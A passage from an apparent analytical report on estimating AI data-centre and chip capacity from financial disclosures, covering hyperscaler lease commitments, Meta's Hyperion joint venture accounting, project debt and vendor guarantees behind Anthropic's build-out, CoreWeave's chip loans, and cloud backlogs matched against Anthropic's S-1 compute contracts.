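| Meta | $278.99 billion | Data centres, colocations and network infrastructure |
| Oracle | $260 billion | Almost entirely data centres |
| Amazon | $137.21 billion | Also warehouses, offices, aircraft and vehicles |
| Alphabet | $85.2 billion | Primarily data centres |

Microsoft (2025) reported a total of $92.7 billion a year earlier, so the total grew about 3.6 times. According to BTW Media, a technology news site, the latest leases begin between fiscal 2027 and 2033 and last from one to 20 years. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their mid-2026 figures come from audited annual reports, while Meta's figure for almost the same date is unaudited.

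Particle's *Microsoft and Meta Add Nearly $50 Billion Each in Future Data-Center Leases* summarises a Bloomberg count from March 2026 that put Oracle's total at $261 billion, almost the same as at the end of May. Oracle may have signed few new leases in between, or it may have signed them as fast as earlier ones began. Of the five companies, Oracle has the nearest start dates. Reuters reports that its leases should begin by fiscal 2029 and generally run for 15 to 19 years.

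Alphabet has the smallest total but the fastest recent growth. Sean reports that it rose 53.2% in the quarter to September, which implies a total of about $130.5 billion. Some of this may not be rent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*, quotes an earlier Alphabet note in which the total included an option to buy an asset, which the company was reasonably certain to exercise. Amazon's total is the least useful for estimating compute because it covers the rest of its business too. However, Sean notes that Amazon breaks down its figure by year, which helps with timing.

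Sean's latest sum for the five companies is about $1.304 trillion. Meta and Alphabet account for about $122 billion of the increase since mid-2026, and the other three account for the remaining $91 billion or so.

Purchase commitments have grown faster than leases. The rating agency Moody's counted $1.57 trillion for the same five companies, up from $528 billion, according to 杨, in *警示AI信用风险，穆迪：美国五大巨头表外义务3年翻至8倍，飙升至2.8万亿美元*, a Chinese news report. Moody's cautioned that not every commitment will lead to a cash payment. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) describes a count by the bank Morgan Stanley that reached $1.7 trillion by including Nvidia and the chip designer Broadcom. That total suits a study of financial risk but would mislead anyone counting hardware, because if Nvidia orders memory for servers that Meta has already agreed to buy, the same equipment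 adds to both companies' commitments.

### From lease dollars to megawatts

A lease total covers many years of rent, so it is not comparable with one year's capex. Meta's leases of about $355.7 billion are roughly two and a half times its 2026 capex forecast of $135–145 billion. If all of them ran for 18 to 20 years, the rent would average $18–20 billion a year, about an eighth to a seventh of that capex. The real average is probably higher because some leases are shorter. Rent also mainly covers buildings and power, while capex includes chips.

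The totals are undiscounted, so they are not comparable with the lease liabilities on the balance sheet either. Rent of $1 billion a year for 20 years adds $20 billion to the note. At a discount rate of 5%, the same lease would add only about $12.5 billion to the balance sheet when it commenced. For the same reason, Reuters warns against adding the $1.09 trillion to the companies' debt.

Meta's July leases are the best ones to convert into megawatts, because Meta disclosed them separately and BTW Media reports that they run 18 to 20 years. Rent of $68 billion over that period averages $3.4–3.8 billion a year. Meta does not disclose the price per unit of power, so a reviewer has to assume one. At an average of $125 to $200 a month per kilowatt of IT power, the leases would cover 1.4 to 2.5 GW.

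Converting megawatts to chips adds more uncertainty. The low end of that range would hold about 1.0 million H100e if filled with H100s, and the high end would hold about 3.0 million if filled with GB200s. Lichtenberg reports that AI hardware typically has a useful life of four to six years, so neither figure is likely to describe the site for long. A building on a 20-year lease could house three to five generations of chips.

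Several facts that a reviewer would need are missing from the notes:

- the location of each site, or even the number of sites;
- the power capacity in megawatts;
- the type and number of chips, where a contract covers computing;
- the split between buildings, power equipment, servers and cloud services;
- the start date of each lease, as opposed to a range that for Meta runs from 2026 to 2036.

Even a precise start date would only be a plan. BTW Media points out that a signed lease does not guarantee a building electricity, since grid connections, turbines and transformers can all arrive late. *Power without delivery*, from Moody's, adds that investors may find it increasingly difficult to tell announced capacity from working capacity "from financial disclosures alone", and suggests satellite monitoring as a check on construction.

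### The Hyperion venture

In October 2025 Meta moved Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, into a joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta (2025) announced that the partners would fund about $27 billion of development costs in proportion to their stakes, which makes Meta's share about $5.4 billion. The money pays for buildings and long-lived power, cooling and connectivity infrastructure, but apparently not for chips.

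Meta contributed land and unfinished buildings to the venture. The Blue Owl funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture paid about $3 billion to Meta. The holding company for Blue Owl's stake raised $27.3 billion by selling bonds. Meta will manage the campus's construction and operation, and will rent the whole campus once it is complete.

The leases start in 2029 and last four years, and Meta can renew them for a total of up to 20 years. Meta puts the rent for the first four years at about $12.31 billion, or roughly $3.1 billion a year. At the same rent, 20 years would cost about $62 billion, but only the initial commitment counts until renewal becomes "reasonably certain", which Lichtenberg describes as a probability above 70%. The same campus could therefore add $12 billion or $62 billion to a company's lease total, depending on whether the company signed for four years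 with renewal options or for all 20.

Because Meta can leave the specialised campus after four years, it protected the venture with a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the property's value falls below an agreed threshold. The threshold starts at about $28 billion and declines over time. If Meta left when the threshold was $25 billion and the campus was worth $15 billion, it could owe the venture $10 billion. Meta does not consider such payments probable and has recorded no liability for them.

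Lichtenberg reports that Moody's objects to this combination of rules. A company that thinks it will probably renew a lease, but is not reasonably certain, can leave both the later rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet. Yet it would owe the rent if it stayed and might have to pay under the guarantee if it left.

Meta discloses its maximum exposure to loss from the venture, which was $45.99 billion in March 2026. This total consists of the rent, the guarantee threshold, Meta's existing investment of $2.37 billion and its future contributions, which are about $3.3 billion by subtraction. The total has no fixed relation to the campus's computing capacity.

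### Why Meta does not consolidate Hyperion

A parent company normally consolidates the companies it controls, but Topic 810 sets a special test for variable interest entities, where voting shares are a poor guide to control. An investor must consolidate such an entity if the investor is its "primary beneficiary". The primary beneficiary has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance, and it also bears losses or receives benefits that could be significant.

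Meta's guarantee exposes it to potentially large losses, so whether it consolidates the venture depends on whether it has the power to direct the venture's most important activities. Meta concluded that these are the activities involved in remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. It does not direct them, so it does not consolidate the venture. In reaching this conclusion, Meta considered how future conditions might affect the value of the campus, including payments it might make under the guarantee.

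Investors and lawmakers have criticised this treatment. Villpress' *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting* summarises their argument that Meta's expertise in AI data centres gives it control in practice. Meta also manages the construction and the property. If Meta is likely to occupy the campus for 20 years, these activities could affect the campus's performance more than finding another tenant would. Meta's case for the treatment is stronger if there is a real chance it will leave early, because the venture's owners would then depend on a new tenant or a buyer.

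Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), accepted the treatment but flagged it as a critical audit matter in the 2025 annual report, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated!* (2026). Auditors use this label for material items that required especially difficult or subjective judgement. It does not mean EY found an error. A longform.social summary of the same news describes such a warning as rare for a single high-profile transaction at a major client.

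The dispute affects whose capex includes the construction spending. If Meta consolidated Hyperion, the full $27 billion would pass through its capex over several years. Under the present treatment, most of it is the venture's spending. An estimate of Meta's data-centre capacity from its capex alone would therefore miss much of the campus, although it would still include the chips if Meta bought them itself.

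Meta may repeat the Hyperion arrangement. In March 2026 it approved a plan to contribute data-centre assets worth $1.48 billion, mostly land and unfinished construction, to a third party so that they could develop data centres together. It classified these assets as held for sale, as it had the Hyperion assets before transferring them. That classification can therefore be an early sign that a project is about to leave the balance sheet.

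### Off-balance-sheet and off-the-books

Hyperion's buildings are off-balance-sheet for Meta because it discloses its obligations but does not record the campus as its own asset. An off-the-books programme is AI computing capacity that is not identifiable in any public record. The two are easy to confuse because both involve something missing from the main accounts, but only the off-the-books programme is secret.

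Critics reasonably argue that off-balance-sheet structures make capacity harder to see. A joint venture can hold a campus that would otherwise appear in the parent's property and capex, and a private venture need not publish its own accounts. Leases that have not commenced appear in neither property nor capex, although they may secure several years of growth. Lichtenberg reports that Moody's has warned that the accounting masks the true economic risk. Moody's counted $662 billion of these leases at the end of 2025, equal to 113% of the five companies' adjusted debt.

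David Gonzales, a Moody's analyst, told Lichtenberg that the companies had not avoided a liability through clever structuring, and that the leases were "yet to be on the balance sheet" because the landlords had not yet delivered the leased property. Reuters likewise notes that the commitments "are not hidden". S&P Global Ratings, another rating agency, included Oracle's $260 billion of leases when it forecast the company's adjusted debt.

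Reviewers trying to identify sites can learn more from Hyperion, an off-balance-sheet joint venture, than from an ordinary data centre that Meta owns outright. Meta named the campus, its location and its partner in a press release, and the notes give the cost, the rent, the lease length and the guarantee. Disclosure rules for entities that a company does not consolidate require much of this detail. If Meta had built Hyperion alone, the spending would have been included in its construction in progress, a single line worth $61.02 billion in March 2026 that also covers servers and network equipment.

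Companies disclose most leases in much less detail, so an accurate total could include an unlisted site. Suppose Meta rented a 100 MW data centre for 15 years and left it out of a declaration to a regulator. At the rents assumed above, the lease would cost $2.3–3.6 billion, or 0.6% to 1.0% of the $355.7 billion. The site could hold 121,000 H100e if Meta filled it with GB200s. Even if Meta reported all the rent correctly, the site would stay hidden unless another public record identified it.

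## Bonds and project loans for data centres

Lenders to a single data centre usually want to know where it is, how much power it has and who will rent it, and some of that information becomes public. When a whole company borrows, the documents contain little about computing capacity, because lenders care mainly about whether the company can repay.

### Four kinds of borrowing

A hyperscaler's general bond is backed by the whole company rather than by a particular asset, and the proceeds go into the company's general cash. The five hyperscalers issued $121 billion of US corporate bonds in 2025, against an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to CNA's *Analysts revise AI hyperscaler debt forecasts after Amazon bond sale* (2026). Amazon raised about $54 billion in March 2026, and dpa-AFX's *Bank Of America Boosts Hyperscaler Bond Issuance Forecast* (2026) links the sale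 to Amazon's investment in OpenAI. Counting the full $54 billion as construction spending could therefore overstate how many data centres Amazon will build.

Project debt is a bond or loan for one site. A project company owns the data centre and repays the lenders from the rent. The lenders normally have little or no claim on the developer's other assets, so they examine the building, its power supply and its tenant closely. If the land is part of their collateral, they record a mortgage in the county's land records, which anyone can search.

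Borrowers use customers' payments for computing to repay loans secured on chips. US lenders usually file a public notice of their claim with a state office, but they can describe the collateral as broadly as "all equipment".

Private credit is lending by investment funds and insurers on terms they negotiate directly with the borrower. It overlaps with project debt and chip loans, because a fund can provide either, but its contracts are usually not made public.

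| Borrowing | What repays it | What outsiders usually learn |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's general bond | The whole company's income | Amount, interest rate and maturity, but no site or chips |
| Bond or loan for one site | Rent from the site's tenant | Site, power, tenant and often the length of the lease |
| Loan secured on chips | Customers' payments for computing | Amount and sometimes the customer, but rarely the number or location of the chips |
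| Private credit | Often lease payments | Whatever the parties announce, the press reports or a listed participant must file |

### Prospectuses, event filings and rating reports

The legal form of a debt sale determines which documents become public. To sell a registered bond, a company files a prospectus with the SEC that gives the amount, interest rate, maturity and planned use of the money. Hyperscalers often describe that use only as "general corporate purposes".

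Companies can avoid registering a bond with the SEC by selling it only to institutions. Under Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, a company can sell a bond directly to a few investors. Rule 144A lets large institutions resell unregistered bonds among themselves, which makes much bigger private sales possible. Project companies commonly use this route. They give prospective buyers an offering memorandum, which can be as detailed as a prospectus, but they do not have to file it with the SEC.

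A listed developer may have to describe the debt in a Form 8-K, where Item 2.03 covers new debts and some off-balance-sheet obligations. Companies often attach the contracts to this or a later report, but they can black out immaterial details that they treat as confidential. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Anthropic had withheld the price per group of chips and the units of capacity that determine part of Amazon's funding.

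Rating agencies have more information than the public does. Their press releases about a project bond typically cover the tenant, the lease, the guarantor and the risk of construction delays. The full report often goes only to subscribers, and the ratings on some private deals go only to the investors.

### Epoch AI's study of Anthropic's build-out

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in US computing infrastructure. Its revenue was then running at less than $9 billion a year. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, made up of $34.5 billion for chips and $15.183 billion for data centres.

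A special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company that exists for one transaction, borrows the money for the chips. Funds managed by Apollo led the lenders, which also included Blackstone, another investment firm, and global banks. The SPV uses the loan to buy racks of Google's TPUs with a capacity of more than 1 GW, and leases the racks to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and principal. Because one company holds the racks, the lease and the debt, lenders can see which payments and equipment support their loan.

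The SPV divided the debt into three tranches, which have different claims on its money:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Repayment order | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Last | No |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom then covers what A1 and A2 investors are still owed, up to $29 billion. B investors depend on Anthropic's rent and the value of the racks. They charge 2.75 percentage points more interest than A2 investors because they lack Broadcom's support and are repaid last. Epoch AI therefore treats this gap, which comes to $660 million a year on $24 billion, as an upper limit on the value of the support.

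The lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. Epoch AI expects the lenders to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. If the chips arrive in proportion to the money, a little over two thirds of the capacity will be in place by then.

The data-centre debt belongs to five project companies, one for each site. Each company builds a data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, a neocloud, which leases the capacity to Anthropic. Google has agreed to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, the site Epoch AI describes most fully, the listed developer TeraWulf raised $3.2 billion at 7.75% and promised to fund completion of the buildings. Fluidstack will start paying rent as TeraWulf delivers each building, on a ten-year lease with two five-year extensions. Google's support begins only when the corresponding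 lease does, so lenders rely on TeraWulf's promise during construction. In return for its support, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Lenders accepted a young company's promise to pay, provided that an established supplier took on part of the risk. A larger deal strengthened that case in October 2026, when Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) announced another SPV to buy chips and networking equipment for Anthropic.

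Other evidence is less encouraging, especially for weaker borrowers. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports that some lenders are now reluctant to take on more AI debt, and that borrowers have shelved some planned bonds. The amounts needed are also much larger than those Epoch AI studied. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want their platform to support more than 20 GW by 2028. At up to $34.5 billion per gigawatt, the chips for 20 GW could cost as much as $690 billion.

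### Debt per megawatt

Epoch AI lists each site's power and debt, so we can test how well a bond alone would predict capacity. The test below estimates each site's power from its debt and the average debt per megawatt at the other four sites, as a reviewer would have to do for a new site.

| Site and developer | IT power | Debt | Debt per MW | Predicted power | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner (TeraWulf) | 378 MW | $3.200 billion | $8.5 million | 280 MW | −26% |
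| Barber Lake (Cipher) | 207 MW | $1.733 billion | $8.4 million | 157 MW | −24% |
| Abernathy (Fluidstack joint venture) | 168 MW | $1.300 billion | $7.7 million | 118 MW | −30% |
| River Bend (Hut 8) | 245 MW | $3.250 billion | $13.3 million | 322 MW | +32% |
| Meridian Arc (Next Frontier and Fluidstack) | 430 MW | $5.700 billion | $13.3 million | 600 MW | +40% |
| All five | 1,428 MW | $15.183 billion | $10.6 million | | |

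Predictions of a site's power from its debt miss by 24% to 40%. No site is close to the overall average of $10.6 million per megawatt, because three borrowed about $8 million per megawatt and the other two about $13 million. Within each group, debt predicts power to within about 7%, but a reviewer who did not know a site's power could not tell which group it belonged to. Five sites with the same tenant are also a small and unusual sample.

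Epoch AI does not explain the difference between the groups. Differences in the share of the cost that each developer borrowed could alone account for the whole gap. If every site cost $13.5 million per megawatt to build, debt would cover 57% of the cost at Abernathy and 98% at River Bend. Construction costs also vary with location, date and the amount of power equipment the developer has to provide.

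Interest is another possible cause, because project companies often borrow extra to pay it before any rent arrives. At Lake Mariner's rate, two years of interest on $3.2 billion would be $496 million, more than 15% of the debt. A longer construction period would therefore raise the debt without adding capacity.

A reviewer also needs to know whether the debt paid for chips. Anthropic's TPU financing comes to at most $34.5 million per megawatt, more than three times the average for the buildings. A $3 billion loan might therefore pay for about 280 MW of data centre without chips, or 67 MW with TPUs installed. Epoch AI does not specify whether the "more than 1 GW" of TPUs is IT power or facility power, which adds to the uncertainty.

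Project debt still gives a narrower estimate than capex did. At the five sites' ratios of debt to capacity, $3.25 billion would correspond to between 245 and 420 MW. The top of that range is 1.7 times the bottom, compared with 3.7 times for Meta's chips. If a company declared only 100 MW at River Bend, the debt would be $32.5 million per megawatt. The company would have to show that the loan also paid for chips, or explain where the other capacity was.

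### Why site debt reveals more than the tenant's accounts

Lenders to a project need its site, tenant and power named because they have little else to rely on, and that requirement made the table above possible. AskFuzz places Barber Lake near Colorado City, Texas, River Bend in St. Francisville, Louisiana, and Meridian Arc in Sullivan County, Indiana. A regulator with Anthropic's declaration could test its completeness by checking whether it listed all three places, which would not be possible with Meta's lease total.

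Anthropic's own accounts are much less useful for this. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. But *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) found no gigawatt figures in the prospectus and no percentage split between types of chip.

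Developers also differ in how much they have to disclose. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 are listed and file reports with the SEC. Fluidstack is private, so outsiders know about its commitments mostly from its partners.

### Vendor guarantees

A vendor guarantee is a supplier's promise to cover part of a customer's debt or rent if the customer stops paying. Suppliers offer guarantees because they sell more hardware when customers can borrow cheaply. Guarantees are useful to a reviewer mainly because the guarantor may be a listed company that must disclose its risk, even when the lenders and the borrower are private.

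The $34.5 billion chip financing is a private credit deal, according to The Paypers, and much of what the public knows about it came from the press. But Broadcom's June quarterly report discloses the limit of its guarantee, $29 billion, as the newsletter capefearadvisors found in *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*. Reporters had estimated the guarantee at $30–31 billion and thought the exact limit was undisclosed. US accounting rules require a guarantor to disclose the most it could have to pay, before subtracting anything it might recover by selling the collateral. Broadcom's limit is slightly below the $30 billion of debt it supports, perhaps because Anthropic will already have repaid some of the debt when the last racks arrive.

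Broadcom did not name Anthropic in that report, only "a customer". It had named Anthropic in an April 8-K about 3.5 GW of TPU capacity, so readers must combine the two filings with public announcements to identify the deal. The lenders are harder to trace because insurers and asset managers report such notes by type of security and do not have to list each borrower in their main accounts.

Whether a company has to disclose a deal also depends on its own size. capefearadvisors notes that Google reports its stake of about 14% in Anthropic together with other investments, while Destiny Tech100, a small fund, named Anthropic as the company behind a $100 million holding. TeraWulf, a small developer, filed an 8-K about a 20-year lease to Anthropic in Hawesville, Kentucky, worth about $19 billion, but did not name the company backing the payments.

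Broadcom has published a formula for its guarantee on the $63 billion deal. According to TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Broadcom, 63 miliardi per Anthropic*, Broadcom could owe 72.5% of the remaining lease payments, minus the value of the racks it receives. If Anthropic defaulted with $40 billion of rent still due and the racks were worth $20 billion, Broadcom would owe $9 billion. Broadcom expects its maximum exposure to be $43 billion and to fall to zero as Anthropic pays. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) puts the senior debt at about $43.5 billion, citing two unnamed people.

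These figures measure Broadcom's financial risk and are a poor guide to compute. The guarantee shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent, while the number of chips stays the same. A default would not remove the chips either. If Broadcom took over the lease and found another customer, a regulator would need to update the user in its register but not the capacity.

Broadcom is also Anthropic's lender, as it has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for chip rent. The notes could cover about a third of a five-year, $125.2 billion TPU lease, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. Rijo writes that the notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt every quarter. After a year, $10 billion of notes would become $10.9 billion of debt, even if Anthropic rented no more chips.

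### When project debt misleads

Analysts who estimate capacity from new debt can count the same building twice when its debt is refinanced. A developer may take out a short-term loan for construction and replace it with a long-term bond once the tenant moves in. If TeraWulf refinanced Lake Mariner's $3.2 billion of debt, an analyst who converted all new debt at $10.6 million per megawatt would count another 300 MW. This error could soon become common, since iAfrica cites a Moody's warning about weaker borrowers' ability to refinance loans that mature between 2027 and 2029.

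Companies that build with their own money leave no project debt, and the hyperscalers built most of their present data centres this way. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve finding that strong cash flows had limited their need to borrow until this year. An analyst could therefore easily mistake growth in their borrowing for equally large growth in construction.

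Undrawn commitments can lead analysts to date capacity too early. The SPV's lenders committed $34.5 billion in the first half of 2026, but the last racks will probably arrive in the second half of 2027, so an analyst who counted the full capacity at signing would be more than a year early. Project companies can also raise the whole sum before construction starts, as the five site companies did, so their debt is evidence of a planned data centre, not a working one.

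The same site can also appear in several companies' records. Lake Mariner's 378 MW could be reflected in TeraWulf's debt and its expected rent, Fluidstack's lease, Anthropic's contract with Fluidstack and Google's guarantee. Adding these amounts would count one campus five times. Adding chip capacity to building capacity can also double-count. The five data centres will house Anthropic's TPUs, so adding the SPV's 1 GW to the sites' 1.43 GW of IT power would overstate the total by 1 GW.

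### CoreWeave's loans against chips

CoreWeave borrows mainly against chips and customer contracts. It uses delayed draw term loans, in which lenders commit a sum at the start and the borrower draws it in stages as it buys equipment. Kirkland (2026), a law firm that advised on the loans, reports that CoreWeave agreed an $8.5 billion facility early in 2026 and a $3.1 billion one in May. The May loan was the first of its kind to reach the public loan market, where banks sold it to a wide group of investors who can trade it. CoreWeave closed a further $2.6 billion facility in August.

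The three facilities add up to $14.2 billion, slightly more than the $14 billion of total debt that Fortune (2025) reported for CoreWeave in November 2025. CoreWeave may not have drawn the full amounts and has been repaying older loans, so its debt has not necessarily doubled.

Estimating the number of chips from the size of the loans is also unreliable. At the $30,000 to $50,000 per GPU used for Meta, $3.1 billion would buy between 62,000 and 103,000 GPUs. The actual number could be higher if CoreWeave paid part of the price from its own funds, or lower if it spent some of the loan on other equipment. CoreWeave also repays chip loans while the chips are still running, so its debt on a cluster can fall by half with no loss of capacity.

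The customer contracts behind the loans are also becoming weaker evidence. Lenders to earlier facilities relied on contracts that lasted until the debt matured. The August loan allows shorter contracts, so CoreWeave will have to find new customers for some of the chips before it repays the loan. CoreWeave's filings also identify its largest customer only as "Customer A", as capefearadvisors notes.

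Some of CoreWeave's borrowing is not tied to particular chips. The Energy Mag reports that the company raised more than $10 billion from unsecured and convertible bonds in the second quarter of 2026. CoreWeave's own chip and power counts are a better starting point for estimating its compute than its debt, although lenders' documents could help to check those counts.

### Total AI-related borrowing

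The broadest current count of new debt is in the Federal Reserve's November 2026 financial stability report. Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*, reports that companies had issued $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, five times the total for all of 2023. This debt made up nearly a third of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies. The count includes registered and Rule 144A bonds but not Section 4(a)(2) placements, so it can miss large private deals.

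EconoTimes also cites a market estimate of $599 billion for 2026, which uses a different definition, and gives a range of $228 billion to $296 billion for the five hyperscalers' bonds alone. Bank of America's narrower count, reported in Mint's *The AI bond bonanza could be a big problem* (2026), covers only investment-grade AI debt. That count had reached $309 billion by August, compared with $136 billion in all of 2025.

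These totals measure new borrowing, including refinancing, rather than the amount outstanding. Richter (2026), in *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*, quotes a speech by Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who expects seven large AI companies to owe more than $800 billion on their balance sheets by the end of 2026. UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations* lists the seven as the five hyperscalers plus Broadcom and Nvidia.

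Barr estimates their other obligations at more than $3 trillion, including over $1 trillion of leases that have not started and over $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts. The Federal Reserve did not discount these payments to present value, and some of them support the debt of other companies. Broadcom's $29 billion guarantee, for instance, covers notes that the SPV owes. Adding the $3 trillion to the borrowing totals would therefore count some financing twice.

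Dividing the $680 billion by $45 million, the approximate cost per megawatt of Anthropic's buildings and chips together, gives about 15 GW. That estimate would be reasonable only if every bond had paid for new AI capacity and borrowers had used no money of their own. Amazon's $54 billion sale alone casts doubt on the first assumption.

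## Cloud backlog and contracts for computing not yet delivered

The customer contracts that support CoreWeave's loans also appear in its backlog, the total of signed business it has not yet delivered. The large cloud companies publish similar totals every quarter. Buyers report the same deals as purchase commitments or leases, so a reviewer can compare the two sides.

### What companies count

Topic 606, the US standard on revenue, lets a company record revenue only as it delivers what it has sold. Remaining performance obligations (RPO) are contracted revenue the company has not yet recorded. *Risk Disclosure Lessons For AI Cos. From Dot-Com Era* (Connor, Huffman and Zhou, 2026) describes RPO as money the company has invoiced but not yet earned, plus non-cancellable orders it has not yet invoiced. Suppose a customer signs a three-year contract for $300 million of computing and pays $50 million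 in advance. If the provider delivers evenly, RPO from the contract falls to $200 million after one year, regardless of the advance payment.

Companies may leave out some contracts:

- those with an original expected length of one year or less;
- those that bill the customer for each unit delivered, such as a fixed price per chip-hour;
- some fees that depend on future usage.

A company has to disclose which of these exemptions it uses, but not how much revenue it left out. If a customer can cancel a three-year contract on 90 days' notice without a substantial penalty, accountants generally treat it as a 90-day contract, which the seller can omit from RPO. Leases fall under a different standard, so a provider that leases a particular cluster to a customer might not count the rent in RPO.

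Anthropic's sales show how much revenue can fall outside RPO. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use. Its RPO in June was about $10.8 billion, less than its revenue for the second quarter alone, which *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026) puts at $11.6 billion.

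No accounting rule defines backlog. Some companies use the word to mean remaining performance obligations (RPO), but CoreWeave (2026) adds "other amounts we estimate will be recognized as revenue" under committed contracts. CoreWeave's total assumes that the company will deliver the capacity and keep it available.

| Company | Total | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | About $625 billion | 31 December 2025 | Commercial RPO, including office software |
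| Oracle | $523 billion | 30 November 2025 | RPO for the whole company |
| Google Cloud | About $240 billion | 31 December 2025 | Backlog of cloud contracts |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | About $578 billion | 30 September 2026 | Backlog of cloud contracts |
| CoreWeave | $132.5 billion | 30 September 2026 | RPO plus other estimated revenue |

Microsoft, Oracle and Google have published new totals since these dates, which are probably higher, because the backlogs of AWS and CoreWeave grew very quickly in 2026. AWS's backlog was $244 billion at the end of 2025 and grew to about 2.4 times that in nine months. CoreWeave's was $104.2 billion at the end of June, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). CoreWeave also earned $3.7 billion in revenue during the quarter, so it must have added roughly $32 billion in contracts.

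Most of that business is for capacity that does not exist yet. CoreWeave had more than 4.6 GW of power under contract at the end of September but only a little over 1.7 GW in use. An estimate of present capacity based on the whole backlog would be considerably too high.

### Anthropic's registration statement

Until October 2026, outsiders knew the commitments of the leading private AI developers mostly from the press and their suppliers. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October, made many of the company's compute contracts public, with their amounts and cancellation terms, though the SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of a prospectus.

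National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that the table of contractual obligations was blank in the first public version of the filing, and that an amendment on 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion. Analysts who had added up the contracts themselves reached very different totals. UA.News, summarising Fortune, gives $542–567 billion, while MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion. A second amendment raised the filing's total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

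The total combines purchase commitments and leases. National Law Review counts about $320 billion as purchase commitments. Yet Mint's *Anthropic IPO* puts Anthropic's spending on cloud capacity at about $510 billion. Both figures could be right if Anthropic accounts for some cloud contracts as leases.

The table below lists the largest contracts with stated amounts. The terms come from Tom's Hardware. The figures for Google, Amazon and Microsoft come from the November amendment, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Nscale and Lambda are neoclouds, and SpaceXAI is the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

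| Seller | Amount | Ends | Hardware | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Five years after each lease starts | Google TPUs | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Google TPUs | Only if Google commits a serious breach |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Nvidia GPUs | On 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | Trainium and other chips | Only if Amazon commits a serious breach |
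| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | Nvidia GPUs | After a breach, or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 2033 | Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs | After a breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 2034 | Nvidia GPUs | For $34.9 billion, if Lambda does not secure its site in time |

### Matching a seller with a buyer

The seller's RPO and the buyer's commitment under a computing contract should be equal, since both are the contract price minus the price of what the seller has already delivered. They can differ for legitimate reasons. A buyer that pays in advance has less left to pay, but the seller's RPO stays the same until it delivers. The companies may also report on different dates, or the seller may use one of the exemptions.

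Anthropic's contract with Amazon requires it to spend at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. If it spends evenly, it would have used about $4.6 billion by the end of September 2026, leaving $105.4 billion, equal to 18% of AWS's backlog. The backlog is large enough to include the contract, but readers can't tell from the total whether it does, because Amazon does not publish a breakdown by customer.

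The change in the backlog is a better test. AWS's backlog grew by about $334 billion in the first nine months of 2026, three times the Anthropic minimum. If it had grown by only $50 billion, Amazon would have had to explain why the contract did not seem to be included.

The SpaceX contract can be compared more closely because both companies described it in registration statements. According to SpaceX's May 2026 filing, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in the first two months. Bloomberg (2026) reported a total of nearly $45 billion. In October, Anthropic reported a total of up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

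The buyer's figure is 2.7 times the seller's, but neither is necessarily wrong. According to UA.News, the companies signed a series of agreements between May and October, so the two filings describe the deal at different stages. Comparing them fully requires SpaceX's later figures. The May filing is still useful because it names the two sites, Colossus and Colossus II, and so links an owner and a user to specific locations. A backlog total doesn't include that information.

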